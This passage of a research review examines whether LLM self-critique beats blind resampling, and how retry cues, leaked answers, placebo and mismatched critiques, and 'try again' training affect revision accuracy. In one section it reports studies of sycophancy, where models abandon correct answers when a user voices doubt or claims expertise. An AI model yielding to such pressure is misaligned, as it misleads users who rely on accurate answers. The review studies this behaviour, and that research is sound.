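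Part of the vote's lead on MATH-500 comes from unfinished answers. Each call was limited to 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long solutions before the final answer, but a vote can still succeed if only some of its samples finish. On the 109 questions where every method gave a readable answer, the vote's lead with the 7B model narrowed from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer significant.

Mirzaei also tested *Reflexion*, which retries only if the model judges its own answer wrong. The 1.5B model approved all 300 of its first answers, so it never reflected. Its score was slightly above the vote's at that very small budget, which could easily be mistaken for a benefit of reflection. When forced to reflect, the model scored 5.0 and 9.0 points below the vote on the two benchmarks.

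### Larger and newer models

Reasoning models may do worse when they revise than when they sample again, if both methods get the same number of attempts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared up to eight independent solutions with a chain of up to eight solutions in which the model could see its earlier work. The study used Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Independent solutions did better on competition mathematics and programming.

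In the chains, simply asking the model to answer again worked better on mathematics than telling it to find and fix problems. The two prompts worked about equally well on programming.

Gu and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. Voting over the solutions in a chain did not close it. Prompt length did not seem to be the cause either, because Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the programming problems normally and 63.2% after 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code. But solutions within a chain were more alike than independent ones. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts while the same test kept failing.

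The models also reasoned much less when they could see earlier solutions, in some cases for fewer than 2,000 tokens on average. So when both methods produced the same number of solutions, the independent attempts used more computation, which may explain part of their lead.

Anchoring appears to be weaker in the strongest models. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put a wrong solution in the prompt and told the model to check it before solving the problem. On 13 difficult problems from the AIME 2025 competition, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 18.8%, GPT-5's from 87.5% to 81.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2% to 90.4%. On 21 problems from another competition, Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4% with or without the wrong solution.

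The wrong solutions came from a few open-weight models, so most models were not revising their own drafts. But Cheng, Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly refine its own answers. Accuracy declined from round to round, while majority voting over independent answers steadily improved accuracy.

Resampling may also be less useful for newer models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared one long run with several independent runs that together used the same amount of computation. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten runs than with one, even though only one of the ten had to succeed. Independent runs still helped substantially on other benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath result shows that splitting the computation into fresh attempts can be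 a poor strategy when each attempt needs a lot of work, although a long run is not the same as a critique-and-revise loop.

No published experiment seems to have compared critique-guided revision with blind resampling on the largest 2026 models at equal output tokens. *DecompGym* comes closest. Reflection beat fresh attempts there but also used an extra call for the diagnosis and a judge's comments. The three newer models in *VRL-Bench* gave mixed results.

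### When nothing can pick the best sample

How much resampling helps depends on the method for choosing among the samples. Tests can identify working programs, and a vote can select a short answer. Neither method works for essays, because no test can identify the best one and no two samples will be identical. A model could choose among the essays, but the result would then depend on how well it judges them.

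Mirzaei had each model write eight solutions to a mathematics problem and then select the one most likely to be correct. The selected solutions were 1.3 to 17.3 points less accurate than a majority vote over the same eight. Compared with a single random sample, they ranged from 3.7 points less accurate to 3.4 points more accurate, so without a vote or a test, the seven extra solutions added almost nothing. The smallest model chose whichever solution came first about three-quarters of the time.

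As Mirzaei points out, self-critique may therefore do better in open-ended writing, where its strongest alternative is unavailable. Drafts can also improve in many small ways, unlike mathematical answers, which are either right or wrong. But resampling can still help with open-ended writing. It was competitive with critiques in the summarisation experiment of Saunders and colleagues, even though their model had been trained to criticise summaries.

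## How much comes from being told that the answer was wrong?

Any critique of a failed draft also carries a correctness signal, and part of the critique's apparent effect may come from that signal alone.

The value of telling a model that its answer was wrong depends on how many answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, this feedback reveals the correct answer. On a maths problem with a numerical answer, it rules out one number among very many, so it helps mainly by making the model work through the problem again.

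### Eight kinds of reflection

Renze and Guven compared a bare cue to retry with seven richer kinds of feedback. They gave nine models, released between 2022 and 2024, an exam of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of ten sets on subjects such as science, mathematics, medicine and law. They turned off random sampling, so repeating a question in the same words would usually have produced the same answer.

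For each wrong answer, the model saw the question, its own reasoning and the correct answer. It then wrote an explanation of its mistake, keywords for the type of error, a new worked solution, instructions for solving the question and general advice for similar ones. A program blanked out the answer options in these texts. The model then answered the question again after seeing one of the texts, all of them, or only the notice that its earlier answer was wrong.

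GPT-4 got 214 of the 1,000 questions wrong at first:

| Text in view at the second attempt | Errors corrected, of 214 | Accuracy on the whole exam |
|---|---|---|
| (First attempt) | – | 78.6% |
| Retry cue only | 41 | 82.7% |
| Keywords | 46 | 83.2% |
| General advice | 54 | 84.0% |
| Instructions | 63 | 84.9% |
| Explanation | 90 | 87.6% |
| Worked solution | 139 | 92.5% |
| Composite (all of the above) | 146 | 93.2% |
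| Composite without the blanks | 185 | 97.1% |

The retry cue produced 4.1 points of the composite's 14.6-point gain, or 28%. The two vaguest texts, keywords and general advice, added only 0.5 and 1.3 points to that.

Renze and Guven tested each condition only against the first answers, but their totals can also be used to compare the explanation with the retry cue. The least favourable case for the explanation is that the 90 errors it corrected and the 41 that the cue corrected had no question in common. Even then, the McNemar statistic is 18.3 (p < 0.001), and any overlap would make the result stronger, so the explanation clearly beat the cue. The keywords may not have clearly beaten it, since even the split most favourable to them, 5 to 0, gives a one-sided p of 0.03.

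The other models vary a great deal. This table shows the share of each model's errors that it corrected:

| Model | Errors | Retry cue | Explanation | Composite | Without the blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 208 | 27% | 56% | 75% | 86% |
| Command R+ | 359 | 29% | 36% | 65% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 383 | 28% | 34% | 41% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 249 | 25% | 24% | 26% | 89% |
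| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 404 | 22% | 51% | 57% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 214 | 19% | 42% | 68% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 624 | 17% | 45% | 47% | 74% |
| Llama 2 7B | 703 | 11% | 23% | 18% | 28% |
| Mistral Large | 277 | 17% | 37% | 62% | 72% |

The cue's share of the composite's gain ranges from 27% for Mistral Large to 97% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 81.3% with the cue and 81.5% with the composite, a difference of two questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 97.2% when its notes still contained the answer, so it could follow them. The blanking program often removed more than necessary, as Renze and Guven acknowledge, and may have left little of use in this model's notes.

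### Leaked answers

A model that sees the correct answer while writing its reflection is doing something closer to explaining that answer than to critiquing its own work. Blanking out the answer afterwards doesn't change this, because the remaining text can still reveal it. One example in the reflection prompt asks for the number of letters in Iowa State University's home city multiplied by the number in its state. The sample solution counts four letters in Ames and four in Iowa and multiplies them, so it gives the answer away even with the final 16 blanked out.

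The sample explanation reveals much less, saying that the model had the right places but made an arithmetic error. Scores rise from the retry cue to the explanation to the solution, but the texts also reveal more of the answer as the diagnosis improves. Renze and Guven concede that several of the texts gave indirect guidance towards the answer. GPT-4 got 49 more questions right with the explanation than with the cue. This is probably the best estimate here of the effect of a critique's content, but it applies to critics that had the answer.

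The results for individual exams fit the view that content helps when it brings new information, though the numbers are small. On mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, the retry cue corrected 9 of GPT-4's 10 errors, and the composite corrected 8. On medical questions, the cue corrected 2 of 23 errors, the explanation 15 and the composite 18. A second try can fix a slip in a calculation, but it can't supply a medical fact that the model doesn't know or has wrong.

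### Elimination in multiple choice

Renze and Guven suggest that the retry cue may help because the model takes more care the second time, or because it chooses its second most likely answer. Choosing the second most likely answer would be a form of elimination. But random guessing among the remaining options would correct 33% of errors with four options and 25% with five, and most of the models did worse than that. GPT-4 corrected 19% of its errors, and no model corrected more than 29%.

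The likely reason is that the retry prompt, as printed, includes the fact that the model answered incorrectly but not which option it chose. The model can avoid its old answer only if it works out what that answer was. A model that repeated its first choice 43% of the time and otherwise guessed among three other options would be expected to score 19%, as GPT-4 did. The actual mixture of repeats, guesses and better reasoning is unknown.

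The retry condition doesn't isolate the effect of being told that the answer was wrong either. Any change to a prompt can alter some answers, so an irrelevant extra sentence might also have corrected a few of the 41 errors. Adding one control with such a sentence, and another that also named the rejected option, would separate the effects of changing the prompt, learning that the answer was wrong, and ruling out an option.

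### Yes-or-no questions

In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) had models read short scenarios and judge whether a claim about cause and effect was valid, so each question had only two possible answers. The benchmark uses scenarios in which a correlation or a familiar story suggests the wrong answer. Some of its verdicts are debatable. For example, all six models accepted that financing deficits with new money caused Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s, but the benchmark counts this as wrong because nobody can observe what other policies would have done.

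In the main experiment, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31.4% of its errors when asked whether it was sure, and 90.5% when given a critique. But the critique came from the benchmark's explanation of the right answer, and the model was also told that its previous answer was incorrect. The 59-point gap therefore combines the effect of the critique with the effect of being told that the answer was wrong.

A later experiment separated them. It used GPT-4 Turbo's 170 wrong answers and 49 of its correct ones, and in some conditions it told the model that its answer was wrong even when it was right. In three of the conditions, GPT-4o wrote the critiques from the scenario and the model's reasoning, without seeing the correct answer. The last column below, which is not from the paper, estimates the net gain if the model revised every answer under that condition, using Chen and colleagues' formula and GPT-4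 Turbo's first-draft accuracy of 87.5%.

| Prompt for the revision | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | +1.3 points |
| "Incorrect", no critique | 81.8% | 30.6% | −16.6 |
| "Incorrect" and benchmark critique | 89.4% | 6.1% | +5.8 |
| "Incorrect" and GPT-4o's causal critique | 84.7% | 10.2% | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o's causal critique only | 55.9% | 0% | +7.0 |
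| GPT-4o's non-causal critique only | 34.5% | 0% | +4.3 |

Most of the improvement on wrong answers came from telling the model that they were wrong. Replacing "Are you sure?" with the benchmark critique and a statement that the answer was wrong raised corrections by 35.9 points, and the statement alone accounted for 28.3 of them. This is unsurprising on yes-or-no questions, where a model that switched its answer whenever it was told "incorrect" would have corrected every error. It would also have changed every correct answer to a wrong one, so it is more notable that GPT-4 Turbo kept about 69% of its correct answers when the prompt falsely called them wrong.

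The critiques did more to protect correct answers than to fix wrong ones. Adding GPT-4o's causal critique to the word "incorrect" corrected only 5 more of the 170 errors, but it reduced the number of correct answers changed to wrong ones from 15 of 49 to 5. The benchmark critique reduced that number to 3, presumably because an explanation of the right answer supports a model that already gave it. An experiment that revised only wrong drafts would not have shown this benefit.

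The causal critique that made no claim about whether the draft was right performed best overall. None of the 49 tests produced a false flip, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would remove most of the estimated 7-point gain.

Chang and Geng conclude that the causal content of the critique led GPT-4 Turbo to correct its errors, because the causal critique corrected 21.4 percentage points more errors than a non-causal critique of similar richness (p = 0.0001). However, the causal critique's advantage over "Are you sure?" was only 2.4 points (95 errors corrected compared with 91). The non-causal critique may have discouraged corrections, since a critique that complains only about other matters can suggest that the causal reasoning was sound.

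A further comparison used a larger version of the benchmark:

| Prompt for the revision | GPT-4 Turbo (782 errors) | GPT-5.2 (369 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 5.2% | 52.6% |
| Non-causal critique of the same length | 52.8% | 74.5% |
| Causal critique | 58.7% | 69.9% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the causal critique raised the score by 53.5 points over the question alone, and the non-causal critique raised it by 47.6, a difference of 5.9 points (p = 0.006). Both critiques used the same framing. If that framing told the model it had been wrong, as in the main experiment, much of the 47.6-point gain may come from that statement. For GPT-5.2, the causal content had no measurable benefit.

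GPT-5.2 also took part in the six-condition experiment, but its results are hard to trust. It got 3.7% of the questions wrong in February 2026 and about 99% wrong in April, with the same prompt. Chang and Geng suspect that the provider changed something. On yes-or-no questions, a 99% error rate looks more like a technical fault than bad reasoning. It would also leave only about ten correct answers, too few for the roughly 49 false-flip tests in each condition.

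Chang and Geng also compared self-critique with other methods without telling GPT-4 Turbo that its draft was wrong. On the same 170 errors, *Self-Refine*, in which the model critiques its own answer, corrected 14.8%, a majority vote over three answers corrected 30.8%, and asking "Are you sure?" corrected 52.9%. However, *Self-Refine* spoiled only 2.0% of correct answers, compared with 8.2% for "Are you sure?". By the same formula, neither of these two methods would change overall accuracy by as much as one percentage point.

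### Doubt without a reason

A question such as "Are you sure?" doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct if the user asks it after every answer. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of such challenges. Ten models answered classification questions from seven tasks, including legal, scientific and logical ones. A simulated user then challenged each answer, right or wrong, and the model could keep or change it. If the reply didn't make the choice clear, the user asked for a final answer.

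Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 points. The wording of the challenge made a large difference:

| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 |
| The user disagrees and claims a PhD in linguistics | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 |
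| The user's teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

The two neutral questions did the least damage. Adding "I don't think so" before "Are you sure?" more than doubled the share of right answers that the models abandoned. The models treated the user's disagreement as evidence, even though it was unrelated to whether the answer was right. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user sycophancy.

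All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so they had some ability to detect errors. But accuracy could still fall, because most first answers were right and, on questions with several options, a model could replace one wrong answer with another. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

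These models are long out of date. Chang and Geng's tests from 2026 suggest lower rates but are small and inconsistent. In their first run, with 20 correct answers per model, "Are you sure?" led GPT-5.2 to change four answers, GPT-4 Turbo to change one, and the other four models to change none. In the later run, GPT-4 Turbo changed 3 of 49 and GPT-5.2 changed none. The low rates don't prove that models have improved, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was one of the four that kept every correct answer, yet it had abandoned 54.9% of its correct answers, averaged over all five challenges, in the 2023 experiment. The task and the wording evidently matter as much as the model.

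### A label, the true answer or an explanation

In open-ended mathematics, ruling out one wrong answer hardly narrows the possibilities, so being told only that an answer was wrong should help less. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding answers that an automatic check marks as correct. Each model then answered about 4,000 of its training questions four times, and the researchers kept the questions it got wrong every time.

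The model revised each wrong answer with one of three critiques in view. The shortest stated only that the solution was incorrect. Another added the true answer. In the third, GPT-4o went through the solution step by step and judged each step. This table shows the share of failed questions for which at least one revision was correct:

| Model | Questions failed four times | "Incorrect" | "Incorrect" and true answer | Step-by-step critique |
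|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.07% | 7.05% | 6.88% | 55.37% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.18% | 11.21% | 12.23% | 66.96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.75% | 8.67% | 10.67% | 20.00% |

Telling the model only that its answer was wrong helped little, and even that small gain may overstate the effect of the label. A model can miss a question four times through bad luck, so it would also have solved some of these questions in four more attempts without being told it was wrong. The experiment did not include this control.

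The step-by-step critique did far better than a label saying the answer was wrong, by a factor of about eight for Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Counted by individual revision, the success rates were 36.47% with the critique and 2.09% with the label, but the first figure covers only the 60% of wrong answers for which GPT-4o produced a usable critique. If all revisions of the other 40% had failed, the critique's success rate would be about 22%, still ten times the label's. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, which succeeded on 30 of 150 questions with the critique and 13 with the label.

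GPT-4o may have supplied the solution as well as a diagnosis. In the example Zhang and colleagues print, the critique finds an error in a geometry solution, describes the correct method and gives the correct answer, 7/25. The critic's listed inputs are an instruction, the question and the failed solution, so GPT-4o may have worked this out itself. Either way, the reviser had access to a separate model's work, so the result supports the value of detailed outside feedback more than that of self-critique.

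Giving the models only the true answer produced the most puzzling result. Fewer than 4% of revisions were correct for any model, though a model that copied the answer should have scored close to 100%. By contrast, most of Renze and Guven's models corrected at least 69% of their errors when the answer remained in their notes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an answer without an explanation gives little guidance. That may be true for reasoning, but it doesn't explain why the models didn't copy the number. Something in the training or the revision prompt probably discouraged copying.

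The differences between the critiques were much smaller when Zhang and colleagues used the revisions for further training. Their method, Critique-GRPO, samples several answers to each question. If all are wrong, the model revises them with a critique in view, and the training then rewards correct revisions along with correct first answers. At test time, the model answers once, without a critique. These are average scores over eight benchmarks:

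| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only (best version) | 42.66% | 64.46% |
| Revisions after "incorrect" | 44.62% | 66.03% |
| Revisions after "incorrect" and the true answer | 45.30% | 66.29% |
| Revisions after a step-by-step critique | 47.08% | 68.26% |

The label appears to provide over 40% of the gain from the full critique. But Critique-GRPO also changes how strongly the training rewards unfamiliar correct answers, and in a separate ablation this change alone added 3.1 points, while the step that introduced the critiques added 0.6. Comparing the last row with the "incorrect" row is cleaner because only the critique differs, and the detailed critique adds 2.5 and 2.2 points. More detail didn't help further. Critiques of about 2,079 tokens led to a score of 46.00%, compared with 47.08% for those of about 683.

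### Training on "try again"

Reinforcement learning may be one reason a bare label did so little in those experiments. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, found that training on single attempts makes models repeat themselves. When they gave a trained model up to five turns per problem, it gave the same wrong answer all five times on about 70% of the problems it never solved.

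Their explanation is that the training concentrates a model's probability on a few answers. If a model gives answer y with probability q(y), two independent attempts agree with probability

Σ q(y)²

where the sum runs over all possible answers. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time will therefore repeat itself at least 81% of the time. This is harmless when the favourite answer is right, but on a problem where it is wrong, retries achieve little unless the model responds to the news of failure.

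Liu and colleagues therefore trained models to respond to it. After each wrong answer, the model saw all its earlier attempts, each followed by a message such as "try again", and had up to five turns. The reward for an episode was

γᵗ − λ(1 − E/T)

if the model succeeded on turn t, and only the negative part if it never did. T is the number of turns it used, E the number of different answers it gave, and λ the weight of the penalty for repetition. With γ at 0.5, a success on the first turn earns 0.5 and one on the third earns 0.125, before any penalty. The model thus has a reason to answer carefully at first and to try something new after a failure.

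The training used mathematics problems. On problems of the same kind, the models solved these shares within five attempts:

| Model | Before training | Trained on single attempts | Trained with "try again" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.9% | 74.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.3% | 79.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.4% | 85.1% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 53.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.8% | 86.7% | 92.2% |

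The gains over training on single attempts ranged from 5.5 to 10.9 points, and they partly carried over to other material. On TheoremQA, which tests university-level theorems, the 7B model's score rose from 33.6% to 42.1%.

Gains on multiple-choice tests are harder to interpret. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, the 3B model's score rose from 66.8% to 85.2%. But a model that never repeats an answer will find the right one by its fourth attempt, even if it guesses at random. Five random guesses, with repeats allowed, would include the right answer 76% of the time, which is more than the model scored after training on single attempts. Learning not to repeat answers could therefore account for the whole improvement. This explanation is much weaker for the mathematics results, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

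The "try again" message seems to matter. Liu and colleagues trained one version of the model with a blank in its place, and the peak success rate was more than 8% lower. Different phrasings of the message worked about equally well. Performance also improved when the message appeared in training but not in the test, so some of the benefit comes from practice at making several attempts rather than from the message itself.

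Liu and colleagues also prove that the best possible strategy with the earlier attempts in view is at least as good as the best strategy without them, because a model can always ignore them. The proof doesn't show that real models reach this optimum, and the small code models that did worse after seeing their failed programs clearly did not. In the paper's main comparison, however, five successive attempts by the model trained with "try again" beat five independent attempts by the model trained on single attempts, by up to 14%. Independent attempts are a weak baseline when training has made a model repeat itself, and all the models had 7 billion parameters or fewer. Still, the result suggests that training can reduce at least some of the harm from seeing a failed draft.

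## Do generic or unrelated critiques work as well as relevant ones?

A critique signals that a draft failed, adds text, and makes a claim about that particular draft. A generic or unrelated critique still adds text but doesn't make that claim, so comparing it with a relevant critique can show whether the claim matters. In most published comparisons, relevant feedback works better, but the margin is often small, and in some tests on very small models it disappeared.

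### What each control removes

A generic critique isn't specific, a mismatched critique isn't relevant, and a shape-matched placebo is neither. General advice occasionally leads the model to find a real fault, so comparing a generic critique with an accurate one measures only how much it helps to name the fault.

The mismatched critique resembles a real critique most closely, so it can look like the strictest control, but it can also make the answer worse. Suppose the model revising the `total` function is told to convert the word to lower case first. If it follows the critique, it will try to convert a number to lower case, and the program will crash. If it ignores the critique as irrelevant, it will in effect make a direct revision. The result depends on how readily the model follows critiques as well as on how useful a relevant critique would have been.

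In the worked example with 200 wrong drafts, the model solved 70 tasks with its own critique and 60 with a placebo. If it solved only 45 with mismatched critiques, an experimenter without the placebo would report a content effect of 25 tasks. Only 10 of these would come from the information in the model's own critiques, and the other 15 would come from the damage done by the mismatched ones. Mismatched critiques can do damage even when every draft is already wrong, because a reviser that follows irrelevant advice wastes an attempt that might have succeeded.

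Relevant critiques worked better in two experiments where models wrote the critiques. Generic feedback did worse than specific feedback in *Self-Refine*, and shuffled feedback did worse than the original in the lie-detection study of Banerjee and colleagues. The experiments below mostly use feedback from tests, or feedback that researchers chose for its accuracy. A model's own critique is more often wrong, so its advantage over generic advice is probably smaller than in those experiments.

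### Failed tests and placebo bullets

İşcan broke down the message that a coding assistant typically shows a model after a failure into its parts. He used 290 cases, each pairing one model with one task it had previously failed to solve. The cases came from three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and two Python benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. A case counted as solved if at least one of four new attempts produced a program that passed two sets of tests. The feedback could quote from only one of these sets.

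| Condition | What the prompt adds to the task | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling | Nothing | 26 |
| Retry cue only | "Your solution failed the tests", with a request for a different one | 23 |
| Program only | A failed program and the retry cue | 8 |
| Tests only | Up to six failed tests | 15 |
| Program and tests | The failed program, its failed tests and the retry cue | 26 |
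| Program and placebo | The same program, generic bullets and the retry cue | 11 |

The main experiment had five conditions, and İşcan added the sixth, with only the retry cue, in a follow-up. For each failed test, the prompt included the input and the correct output but not what the program had returned or why, so the model had to diagnose the failure itself. One placebo bullet was "the result is deterministic for the same inputs".

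Comparing the last two rows comes closest to isolating the effect of content. The model solved 22 cases only with the real tests and 7 only with the placebo (p = 0.0041). Prompt length probably doesn't explain the difference, because the prompts averaged 1,483 characters with the tests and 1,476 with the placebo. But the tests contained more numbers and code, which might matter for reasons other than their meaning.

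Content also accounts for most of the gain over showing the program alone. The real tests raised the number of solved cases from 8 to 26, while the placebo raised it only to 11. The three extra cases could be luck, since the model solved 11 cases with the placebo bullets that it failed without them, and solved 8 without the bullets that it failed with them.

Showing the model the failed tests without the program seemed to hurt. It solved 12 cases only with the tests and 23 only with blind resampling. This suggests that the tests helped mainly as information about a program the model could see, since they should have helped even without the program if they clarified the task. The evidence is indirect, because the condition with both program and tests also included the retry cue. However, the cue alone had no clear effect. The model solved 15 cases only with the cue and 18 only with blind resampling.

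These results are good evidence that relevant feedback can beat filler, but they give little reason to think the feedback was worth giving. Showing the model its failed program reduced the number of solved cases from 26 to 8, perhaps through anchoring. Adding the tests only brought the number back to 26, which a developer could also have achieved by leaving the program out of the prompt.

The tie at 26 cases is imprecise. The 95% interval for the difference extends about 4.4 percentage points, or roughly 13 cases, in either direction. After two of the four attempts, feedback had solved 17 cases and resampling 8. Resampling then solved 18 more in its last two attempts, but that improvement was luck, because a blind attempt has the same chance of success every time.

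The two methods each solved 26 of the 290 cases, with only 6 in common. Luck could produce most of this difference, since two random selections of 26 cases would share only two or three on average. The small overlap therefore doesn't show that the methods suit different tasks.

### Nearly correct programs and a second sample

Feedback on a draft should be more useful when the draft is nearly right. İşcan found signs of this when he grouped the cases by the share of quotable tests that the best failed program had passed. In the 109 cases where it had passed at least a third, showing the model the program and its failed tests solved a net 10 more cases than resampling. In the 159 cases where it had passed none, the same feedback solved a net 8 fewer.

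He noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so he ran a new test on 69 cases with nearly correct programs. Feedback solved 6 more cases than resampling (p = 0.073) but only 1 more than the placebo. A more detailed report with the program's actual outputs and error messages did no better, solving 3 more cases than resampling and 1 more than its own placebo.

A simple explanation is that the model may need only a nearly correct program and a request to fix it, so the bullets hardly matter. But the test was too small to establish this. The content effect in the main experiment was about 5 percentage points, which would be only three or four of the 69 cases here, so a lead of 1 is consistent with an effect of that size.

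The comparison with the placebo reversed in a separate sample of 60 cases, where the model solved 1 case only with the real tests and 3 only with the placebo. Only these four cases distinguish the two conditions, and if content made no difference, a result at least this unfavourable to the tests would occur by chance about 31% of the time. Adding this sample to the main one weakens the evidence for a content effect but doesn't eliminate it. In the combined sample, the model solved 23 cases only with the real tests and 10 only with the placebo, with a one-sided p of about 0.018.

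The result also varied across the six combinations of model and benchmark. The real tests beat the placebo in four, tied in one and lost by one case in the other, so it is unclear how well the effect would carry over to other tasks and especially to larger models.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* is a single-author preprint whose data is available only on request. The author recorded his hypotheses in his own version-control system, where outsiders cannot easily check them. His automatic audit at first rejected the main run because 34 of its 7,000 outputs were identical to outputs from an earlier run with the same prompts. After finding that the two runs had used different random seeds, he changed the audit rule and reported both verdicts. The change seems reasonable, but independent replication would be more convincing.

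There is one partial replication. In the earlier run, on the same 290 cases, resampling and the program with its failed tests each beat the program alone by a net 18 cases. They did so again with new random seeds. The result is therefore less likely to be a fluke of the random draws, but it may not hold for other tasks.

### Error content in prompts and in training

*Form, Not Content?* tested prompts based on a model's errors against a placebo. A controller, a separate program that learned from the errors in failed attempts, chose among six repair actions and wrote a prompt based on those errors. The placebo kept the task and the layout of the prompt but replaced the facts about the errors with filler. The model solved 10 of 40 tasks with the controller's prompts and 12 with the placebo.

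The first version of this placebo was badly flawed because it also removed the programming task. A model can't solve a task it hasn't seen, so almost any real feedback would have worked better. İşcan discovered the mistake in a pilot and corrected it before the main test. A placebo should remove only the information being tested, and an experimenter has to read the actual prompts to be sure it does.

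The score of 12 to 10 does not show that error content and filler work equally well. If the two scores are independent, a rough 95% interval for the content effect runs from −25 to +15 percentage points. The first study's effect of about 5 points, or 2 tasks out of 40, is well inside that range. The experiment was unlikely to detect an effect that small, since the controller had to beat the placebo by at least 5 tasks, or 12.5 points, to pass.

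To establish equivalence, a researcher has to decide how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule out a difference that large. By the same rough calculation, narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 points would take about 600 tasks. İşcan states that he did not test for equivalence and that a tie should not be read as equivalence, so the question in his title is still open.

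The 12 and 10 are also provisional, because they count programs that passed the screening tests but were never run on the hidden ones. In the first study, 35 cases passed the equivalent screening tests with real feedback, and 26 of them also passed the hidden tests. The plan was to run the hidden tests only if error content did better in the first round, so nobody knows how many of the 22 programs would have passed them.

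Small models might be unable to use feedback they have only just read in a prompt, but able to learn from it in training. İşcan tested this with adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. He trained one adapter on 1,964 examples that paired a task and a failed program with the errors in that program. For the control, he trained another on the same material with the errors assigned to the wrong tasks, which is the training equivalent of putting a mismatched critique in the prompt.

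On the same 40 tasks, the model solved 8 without an adapter, 8 with an adapter trained on the real errors, and 10 with one trained on the shuffled errors. Both adapters were trained on the same number of examples for the same number of steps. Switching the adapter off restored the original output exactly, so the two scores of 8 were not caused by an adapter failing to load.

The test's design limits what it can show about critiques. The model made its first two attempts at each task without any feedback. After that, it saw its previous failure and the real errors in all three conditions. The experiment therefore tests whether training on errors adds anything beyond showing them to the model.

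The published counts also imply that 20 of the 26 successes came in those first two attempts, before the model had seen any errors. The scores therefore mostly measure how well three versions of a model solved tasks from scratch. They give little reason to think that a relevant critique would be useless to a model revising a draft.

Even together, the two studies provide little evidence about self-critique, because their feedback came from running programs and their models were far smaller than those people normally ask to criticise their own work. A larger model might follow a precise critique better, or it might benefit less from one.

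### Feedback that changes a draft without improving it

A model can change a draft substantially in response to a critique without getting closer to the right answer. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (Wu, Yu and Yin, 2026) measured separately how much a draft changed and how much it improved.

In their code experiment, a model tried to fix a real bug from each of two software projects. One bug affected the way a function rounded file sizes up to the next unit. The other affected spaces at the end of a file pattern. The model revised its program for ten rounds without seeing the hidden tests, and it settled on a version that ran but was still wrong. Wu and colleagues then continued from that version with different kinds of feedback. The table shows the share of hidden tests passed, averaged over five runs:

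| Feedback | File-size bug | File-pattern bug |
|---|---|---|
| None (continued revision) | 14.3% | 40.0% |
| Generic | 14.3% | 40.0% |
| Mismatched | 13.7% | 40.0% |
| Report of the error | 46.9% | 52.0% |
| Root cause of the error | – | 100% |

Generic feedback changed the programs substantially but didn't improve the score for either bug, so encouraging the model to try something different was not enough.

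A report of the error, though relevant, was not always enough either. On the file-pattern bug, it led to a complete repair in some cases and a worse program in others, and the 95% interval for its average effect runs from −10.7 to +38.7 percentage points. When the feedback identified the root cause, all five runs ended with a fully correct program.

This clearly demonstrates that content can matter, but not how often it does. Wu and colleagues chose the two bugs after preliminary tests, partly because targeted feedback produced an informative contrast, which favours bugs on which relevant feedback works. They acknowledge this and describe the results as case studies. Five runs on one bug also show only that the diagnosis reliably fixes that bug. Finally, a message that identifies the root cause may come close to stating the solution, and a self-critique could do the same only if the model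 found the cause itself.

In a second experiment, a model revised abstracts until they had almost stopped changing, then received targeted, generic or mismatched feedback. The researchers measured how far each new version was from the one the model would have written without feedback. The distance was about 0.54 with targeted feedback, 0.43 with mismatched feedback and 0.26 with generic feedback.

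They then calculated useful movement as

useful movement = distance moved × gain in quality

and counted any loss of quality as zero. The average was about 0.09 for targeted feedback and close to zero for the other two. Mismatched feedback had produced a large change with almost no benefit.

In the experiment, mismatched critiques changed the text nearly as much as targeted ones, but in a different direction. This is a good reason not to judge a critique by the size of the revision that follows. Mismatched critiques are also not a neutral baseline, because they changed the text more than generic ones did. The generic critiques moved it in roughly the same direction as the targeted ones.

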